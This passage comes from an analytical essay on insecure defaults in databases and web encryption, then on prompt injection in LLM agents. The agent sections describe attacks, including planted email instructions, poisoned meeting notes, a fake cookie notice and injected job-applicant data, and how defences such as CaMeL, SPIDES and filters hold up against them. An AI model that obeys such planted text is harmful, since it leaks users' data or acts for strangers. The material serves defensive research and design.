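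Version 3.6 came out later that year. Ottenheimer's *New MongoDB 3.6 Security Features* presented the new default as something users expected and didn't describe it as a response to the attacks, though the timing suggests the attacks played a part. The change broke connections from other machines until an administrator listed the addresses on which the server should accept them, but it did not require passwords. A ticket in MongoDB's issue tracker pointed out that the upgrade notes explained how to reopen the server without first telling readers to secure it. The notes now include a warning.

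Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, repeated the Shodan search for the security company Flare.

| Date | MongoDB servers open without a password | Count by |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nearly 30,000 | Shodan |
| Later in 2015 | At least 35,000 | Shodan |
| January 2026 | About 3,100 | Morag, using Shodan |

The number of open servers fell by about 91% in ten years, and those still open were only 1.5% of the 200,000 or more servers that Morag could see. The safer default probably caused some of the decline, but the ransom attacks also destroyed open databases and frightened their owners. The rise in 2015 shows that a safer default can have little immediate effect if people carry over their old settings.

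Copied settings also undo the default on new servers. Morag found 763 container images (ready-made packages of software) on the public library Docker Hub that started the database with this command:

```
mongod --bind_ip=0.0.0.0
```

The container configures MongoDB to accept connections on every network the machine belongs to. If the user opens the container's port to the internet without setting a password, the database is as exposed as it would have been in 2012. Attackers had already wiped 1,416 of the 3,100 open servers. Victims who paid often got nothing back, according to Morag.

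Elasticsearch, a search engine that many companies use to store records, had the same problem. According to SecurityWeek, about 35,000 Elasticsearch servers were exposed to the internet in January 2017, and the ransom attackers had already reached more than 600 of them. Elastic, the company that makes Elasticsearch, made the necessary security features free in version 7.1 but left users to switch them on. Version 8.0, released in early 2022, turned them on by default.

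Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) explained why waiting for users to turn on security had failed. People built a test system with sample data and ignored security, which was reasonable at that stage. The project then became popular, and the test system went into service without anyone revisiting security. The first LangChain components went from laptops to public websites in the same way.

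Elastic automated more of the security setup than MongoDB had. When someone first starts Elasticsearch 8.0, the software sets up logins and encryption. It also generates tokens for connecting Kibana, Elastic's companion program, or adding servers to the same database. But an administrator can still turn these protections off. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Open Elasticsearch server exposes 676 million US identity records* reported that a server running version 8.15.2 required no login. This single case doesn't show whether exposure has fallen overall.

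Moltbook, a site for AI agents, had a similar exposure in early 2026. Williams (2026), in *AI agents expose risks in insecure default databases*, cites a 404 Media report that outsiders could access the database behind other users' agents. Blair Rampling of the database company Percona told Williams that defaults "are optimised for developer velocity, not for security". Percona sells help with such problems, but his account matches Elastic's. He also warned that an attacker who can alter an agent's stored data may be able to control the agent and act with the permissions its owner gave it.

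More AI software is appearing on the open internet. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that Censys found 294,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The figure counts services an attacker can find, some of which may require a login.

### Web encryption

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, sends them as readable text, so anyone on the route can read or alter them. Its encrypted form, HTTPS, became a standard in 2000. For years, sites used it mainly for payments, because the card industry required it. In 2017, half of the most popular websites still used HTTP by default, and most smaller sites didn't support HTTPS, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

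A site needs a certificate, a digital document that proves its identity to browsers, before it can offer HTTPS. Certificates cost money, and installing one was difficult even for specialists. Owners of small sites had little reason to get one, because if somebody spied on a visitor, the visitor was harmed and the owner usually lost nothing.

Bucknall and colleagues attribute the eventual spread of HTTPS to three changes. A service called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and simpler to obtain. Browsers began to warn people who visited unencrypted sites, which gave site owners a reason to switch because visitors might leave. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

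Browser makers also warned users about unencrypted pages instead of blocking them, which in 2017 would have cut users off from much of the web. Old sites kept working, but their owners had more reason each year to switch to encryption. The warnings would have been harder to justify back when every small site had to buy a certificate.

### Who could change the default, and why they did

| | Office macros | MongoDB | Elasticsearch | Web encryption |
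|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger or remedy known | 1995 | 2012 | 2017 at the latest | 2000 |
| Default changed | 2022 | 2014 in Linux packages, 2017 in all downloads | 2022 | Gradually, mostly after 2015 |
| Who changed it | Microsoft | MongoDB | Elastic | Browser makers, Let's Encrypt, US government |
| What broke | Macros in some shared files, templates and add-ins | Connections from other machines | Connections without a login | Little, though old sites showed warnings |
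| Measured effect | Macro spam down 93% in 2023 | Open servers down about 91% from 2015 to 2026 | Unclear | HTTPS became widespread |

In every case, a few organisations controlled a choke point that most users had to pass through. Microsoft could change Office on its customers' computers with an update. Browser makers decided what visitors saw on websites that other people ran. MongoDB and Elastic had less control because they could set the default in a new version but couldn't make anyone install it or discard an old configuration file.

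Control of a choke point isn't enough, though. PHP's developers had that control and took 11 years to remove the functions that encouraged SQL injection. Camera makers could have stopped using one password for every camera of a model at any time, but many did nothing until governments passed laws. They also had less reason to act, because the Mirai botnet used their cameras mainly to attack other people. By contrast, Microsoft's customers were opening infected documents, MongoDB's users were losing their databases, and browser makers were acting on behalf of their users. This difference fits Anderson and Moore's argument about incentives.

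Public incidents were less decisive. Microsoft removed the macro button 23 years after the Melissa virus. MongoDB made its first change before the ransom attacks and its second afterwards. Network operators were slow to verify routes even after a false announcement took YouTube offline in 2008. An incident can make a change easier to defend to annoyed customers, but someone still has to be able to make it.

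Every vendor's change broke something, and every vendor left users a way to restore the old behaviour. The effort this took mattered a great deal. Macros were off by default both before and after 2022, but the change made them harder to turn on. Before, users could click a button without thinking; afterwards, they had to unblock the file through its properties, which takes several deliberate steps. Fallbacks also leave some systems exposed for as long as old configuration files still work or MCP clients can still use unrestricted registration.

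Adoption can stay low without a choke point, as it has for DNSSEC, the security extensions for the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS works like a directory, giving a browser the numerical address for a website's name. With DNSSEC, the owner of a name signs its directory entry, and the visitor's network checks the signature. Both steps are needed to protect a visit. If 10% of owners sign their entries and half of all networks check them, only about 5% of visits are protected, assuming the two are unrelated. An owner who signs first therefore does extra work for little benefit. Bucknall and colleagues partly blame this kind of collective problem for DNSSEC's single-digit adoption.

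A browser that rejected domain names not signed with DNSSEC would block most of the web, and users would soon ignore a warning that appeared on nearly every page. HTTPS has also made DNSSEC less urgent. An attacker who sends a visitor to the wrong computer usually can't present a valid certificate for the real site, so the browser warns the visitor anyway.

This comparison is biased because it consists mostly of defaults that vendors changed. It can show what successful reversals had in common, but not how often vendors with the same control and motives left an insecure default in place.

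### Whether AI makes replacement cheaper

Vendors often keep an old design because rewriting the software and checking that the new version works would take too many people too long. AI models that write code could reduce the labor and time required. A model could rewrite an old component and produce a computer-checkable formal proof that the new version has a particular property.

If a model could cheaply prove that a rewritten component had no memory errors (faults in which a program reads or overwrites data it shouldn't), a vendor would have a weaker case for patching the old component indefinitely. David's argument about the cost of patching would then favour redesign earlier in a product's life.

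AI models could also make migration easier by reducing the work of programming. Before the macro block, a company had to find out which of its spreadsheets contained macros, who still used them and whether a supplier could sign them. An AI model could plausibly do much of that work and rewrite simple macros in a safer form. It could also replace database queries built by joining strings in an old PHP program with parameterised queries.

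A proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. Proving that the software had no memory errors would not have helped with the defaults in this comparison, because the software was doing what its makers intended. Early MongoDB accepted connections from strangers because its developers had configured it that way, and it would have done so even without bugs. A proof could have helped only after someone decided that the program should refuse those connections.

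A vendor that rewrites its software also has to find out how other people rely on it, including in ways it never planned for. Microsoft tested its change in preview for months and still paused the rollout after customers complained. AI-written tests might uncover more of these uses in advance, but the vendor would still have to choose which ones to break.

Getting the new version to users is a separate problem. Owners have to install it and stop carrying over their old settings, and a device whose maker has gone out of business may never receive it. AI can also make the problem worse, as with the coding agents that keep installing abandoned MCP servers. For DNSSEC, the effort of writing code is hardly the obstacle, since working software has existed for two decades and most domain owners still have little reason to use it.

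## Safer agent designs and what they cost

AI may make it easier to rewrite an agent, but a rewrite helps only if developers have a better design to switch to. Likewise, lock-in to the ordinary agent loop, which developers adopted early and partly by accident, does harm only if there is a better way to build an agent.

The loop's main security weakness is that the same model reads untrusted text and chooses the next action. Several newer designs separate these two jobs. They block most or all prompt injections in tests, but they usually complete fewer tasks and cannot do some tasks at all.

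### The stranger's email in three safer designs

The email agent's user might ask it to answer the stranger's enquiry using the company's price list. In the ordinary loop, the planted request for confidential correspondence can then lead the model to search the mailbox.

A plan-first agent decides on its steps before it reads anything untrusted. Here the plan would be to open the enquiry, open the price list, draft a reply and send it to the enquirer. The software carries out only these steps, so the planted text can't add a search, though it can still affect the wording of the reply.

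Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that some plans give an attacker more opportunities than others. If the user asks the agent to find whatever the sender wants in recent emails, the plan has to include a search. A hidden instruction could then make the agent search for other sensitive material and encode it in the reply in invisible characters.

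Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divided the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. The enquiry would go through the system like this:

1. The privileged model asks for the latest enquiry. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
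2. The privileged model asks for a reply to `$VAR1` based on the price list.
3. The controller gives the enquiry and the price list to the quarantined model, and stores its draft as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to send `$VAR2` to the enquirer.

The privileged model receives only the names `$VAR1` and `$VAR2`. The planted text may manipulate the quarantined model, but that model can't search the mailbox or send anything. Willison still called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection.

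*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) also describes a flaw in the design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out in 2025. For example, a user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, and if an attacker has planted text there, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then follows its plan correctly but sends the document to the wrong person.

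Debenedetti and colleagues' own system, CaMeL, turns the plan into a short program. For the enquiry, it might be:

```
message = get_latest_enquiry()
prices  = read_file("price list")
reply   = quarantined_model("Draft a reply", message, prices)
send_email(to=message.sender, body=reply)
```

The software that runs this program records where each value came from. For `reply`, the sources are the stranger's message and the price list. If the program had also read the payroll file, `reply` would carry that file's restrictions too, and a rule could stop the agent from sending it to a stranger. In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so CaMeL would prompt the user before sending the document unless the address was already on a trusted list.

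Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write these rules and keep them up to date, and that people may tire of approval requests. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the system by checking a plan against formal rules before it runs.

### Six patterns with one principle

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include these designs among six that follow the same principle. Untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action after a model has read it.

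| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan first | The agent fixes its steps before reading | Change the content of a step, such as an email's wording |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get its own document wrongly included |
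| Dual model | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Corrupt a draft or an extracted value |
| Plan as code (CaMeL) | A program fixes the steps, and software can track each value | Change content that the rules allow |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first lookup, if it was in the request |

The patterns suit some jobs better than others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that a stranger's text should very rarely determine which steps an email and calendar assistant takes, so following a flexible enough plan would make the assistant only slightly less useful. An agent that repairs software is harder to plan for, because the next step often depends on which test has just failed.

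### How many tasks the protection costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection on three of the four task areas in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but with four of the five models it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most.

CaMeL completed none of the 60 harder tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which cover shopping, GitHub and daily life. Each task requires the agent to change its plan along the way and follow a legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in first.

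| Benchmark | Model | Completed without protection | Completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 0% |

CaMeL's scores of zero show that it can't express tasks that need replanning. Li and colleagues chose only tasks of this kind, so their results don't measure how often such tasks occur. In AgentDojo, only 6 of 97 tasks need replanning. The share in real work is somewhere in between, but nobody has measured it.

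Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

CaMeL also needed an exact description of what each tool returns, because the planning model writes code to handle the results before it can see them. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a small task, done once per tool, but it could still be a nuisance for a developer who connects an agent to hundreds of other people's tools.

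Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planner must prepare for pages and pop-ups it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program with a branch for each situation it could predict. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

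Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of 109 tasks an unprotected Claude model had solved, the protected agent solved 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts and 31 (28%) in a single attempt.

The extra computation depends on how often the planner runs. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. A similar design called Fides, which calls the planner for each step, used 29.6 times as many because it sent the whole history again every time.

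### Newer designs that keep the loop

Some recent systems let the model choose each step but limit what it can see or do. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that use a web browser. Website owners label parts of their pages as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. The software replaces untrusted text, such as a customer review, with a placeholder like `[var_2]`, and the agent continues with the rest of the page.

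If the agent needs to read the review to choose its next step, it can reveal the text. The software then treats every later choice the agent makes as possibly influenced by a stranger, and asks the user for permission before the agent does anything consequential on a site where the user may have an account. This lets the agent replan, which CaMeL's fixed program does not allow, but the user has to answer some permission prompts.

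SPIDES completed between 67% and 86% of 56 ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With two of the five models, it completed more tasks than any other method tested and more than running without protection, partly because hiding passwords and similar text prevented some refusals. No attack succeeded, even though Zverev and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the output of any model that had read untrusted text. A run cost between $0.37 and $1.42, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without protection.

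Two assumptions in this test are generous. SPIDES asked for approval 1.84 times per completed task, and the simulated user always answered correctly, unlike most of Anthropic's paid testers. The test websites also had complete and accurate labels. On a site that the user trusts, SPIDES treats anything unlabeled as trusted and public. This default is not fail-safe, because a site owner who forgets to label the reviews exposes the agent to whatever strangers write there.

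Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, put fixed labels on tools and databases instead. Their system, SEAgent, tracks information through an ordinary agent loop and blocks forbidden combinations of calls. They report that no attacks succeeded and the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. An earlier design that isolated each tool completed up to 34% fewer. But they measured protection and usefulness on different benchmarks, so the results don't show both on the same tasks.

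ROPE, from several of the researchers behind AutoDojo, allows a sensitive detail such as a payee only if it can trace that detail back to the user. In their AgentDojo tests, it lowered the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. If independent researchers get similar results, agents can already be protected with a much smaller loss of completed tasks than CaMeL's scores suggest.

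*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that in systems with several agents, giving sensitive tools only to particular agents can reduce the loss of usefulness. However, protecting each agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on three cooperating agents and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but copied it into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Adding a separate channel for data between the agents fixed this.

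### Whether the boundary can sit outside the model

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks developers may never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection, because a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data. A database executes instructions but only stores data, so a parameterised query can keep the two apart. A model processes all text the same way, so developers cannot confine data to a separate operation.

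He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to work and limit the damage. He suggests that a task may not be a good use for a model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

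Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that a system can be secure even if the model inside it is not. In CaMeL, an ordinary program separates instructions from data, and the model that writes the plan never receives untrusted text. David C largely accepts this. He recommends safeguards outside the model that don't depend on its judgement, and he cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on the subject. He claims that a model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, which is compatible with their view that developers can build one around it.

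The boundary outside the model still protects less than a parameterised query does. Such a query works because the database can process the name a customer typed without interpreting it. An agent's task usually depends on what an email means, so some model must read the email and may follow instructions in it. CaMeL limits what that model can do, but the model's answer may still be false or malicious.

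Plans for browsing the web often include a step that closes cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues exploited this by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. The agent followed its plan exactly, clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Checks against the page's underlying code and checks by a second model did not reliably stop such attacks.

If a developer only makes prompt injection less likely, any attack that succeeds can use every tool the agent has. Rules enforced outside the model can limit what the agent does, but attackers can still corrupt the content of permitted steps and exploit mistakes in the rules. Neither approach helps a user who pastes a stranger's text into their own request, because the agent trusts the whole request.

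### Why a 99% filter is not enough

Filters that look for planted instructions are easier to add than any of these designs. Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that a filter which works 99% of the time is good enough because no security measure is perfect. A parameterised query, by contrast, protects completely against SQL injection when a programmer uses it correctly. If someone finds a query that isn't parameterised, the programmer can fix it and restore complete protection.

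A filter's mistakes are harder to eliminate because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction and trying again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Ma and colleagues tested defenses against attackers who adapt. A filter called PIGuard blocked all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini. But when another model rewrote the attacks over six rounds, using only information about which ones had worked, 28% succeeded. PIGuard and another filter also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by between a quarter and a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

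Willison's standard is right for an agent that can empty a bank account unattended, but too strict for one that sorts newsletters, where an occasional successful attack would do little harm and a filter that is easy to add might be worth having. His comparison also makes the alternatives look slightly better than they are. CaMeL's guarantee depends on correct rules, and a wrong rule can go unnoticed for as long as a forgotten SQL query.

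### The case for the ordinary loop

Willison wrote a version of the ordinary agent loop in a few dozen lines of Python, and a developer can understand all of it in an afternoon. CaMeL needs two model roles, its own software for running plans, a record of where each value came from and a set of rules, and each of these can contain mistakes.

The loop also handles steps nobody foresaw. If a shop asks for a code it has just emailed, an ordinary agent can open the mailbox and find it, but an agent following a fixed plan that didn't include the mailbox fails. *Learning to Inject* (2026) concludes that designs which fix the plan first "sacrifice the flexibility that makes LLM agents useful in practice".

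The tasks that need this flexibility are also the easiest to attack. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user had left open. Without any defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43% of the time when the user had specified everything and 88% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to outside text. For example, a user might tell the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, where a planted instruction looks just like a real one.

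Better models have made the ordinary loop safer without any redesign. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, planted instructions succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. These were fixed attacks, though, and the researchers note that adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have beaten every leading model evaluated. Better models also improve the alternative designs, since a stronger planner foresees more situations. The ordinary loop and its alternatives may therefore become closer in both usefulness and safety.

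Developers have to weigh the attacks a safer design prevents against the tasks it fails to complete. As a rough example, suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks, 1% of them contain a planted instruction, and 1% of those instructions work. A design that stops every attack but fails on 13 more tasks in every 100 would prevent one attack and lose 1,300 completed tasks. If adaptive attackers succeed 20% of the time, it would prevent 20 attacks, or one for every 65 tasks lost.

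A leaked mailbox may do far more harm than 65 failed tasks, since a user can often do a failed task by hand. But part of the harm from a leak falls on other people, so a developer who counts only their own losses will choose the ordinary agent loop too often.

### What the missing products show

Wang, Li and Tian found no trust labels in the 21 products they surveyed for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. They think the main reason is that labelling requires people to reason about where data came from in a way that doesn't match how they normally think. They argue that vendors learned from experience that people's direct decisions are more reliable, and deny that vendors are lazy or technically conservative.

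The absence of labelling from the surveyed products shows that vendors found other protections easier to sell or build. It doesn't show that labelling fails in practice, because the survey found no released product that uses it. The survey also counted only features that users can see, so it could have missed labels that a product applies internally. With SPIDES, users supply only a list of trusted websites and website owners provide the detailed labels, which avoids much of the difficulty that Wang, Li and Tian describe.

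Timing is another possible explanation. When the survey was completed in April 2026, CaMeL was about a year old and SPIDES did not yet exist. The survey also found no product that automatically checked each action against the user's original request. By August, Claude Code's classifier was doing something close to this by default for many users, so a count of zero can change within months if one large vendor acts.

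Deployment still lags well behind the research. In October 2026, Zverev and colleagues wrote that most defences in use were probabilistic, meaning they make an attack less likely to work but can't rule it out. Vendors may not have adopted labelling because they were locked in to the ordinary loop, or because they sensibly judged the alternatives too restrictive, and the survey doesn't show which.

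### An avoidable error for some jobs only

Whether the ordinary loop is a mistake depends on the job. For a new agent that answers routine enquiries, a developer can write the steps down in advance, so a safer and feasible option has existed since 2025 at the latest. Giving that agent an ordinary loop, access to a full mailbox and unrestricted sending today is probably a third-degree error in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms. The main doubt is how many tasks the safer version would fail, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' estimate for email assistants is a judgement, not a measurement.

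For agents that repair software, browse unfamiliar sites or work through a list someone else wrote, the evidence supports at most a second-degree case. The loop is insecure for these jobs, but no one has yet shown an alternative that does them about as well under realistic conditions. A good test would run a system such as SPIDES on tasks like AgentDyn's, with current models, tired users and websites their owners haven't labelled.
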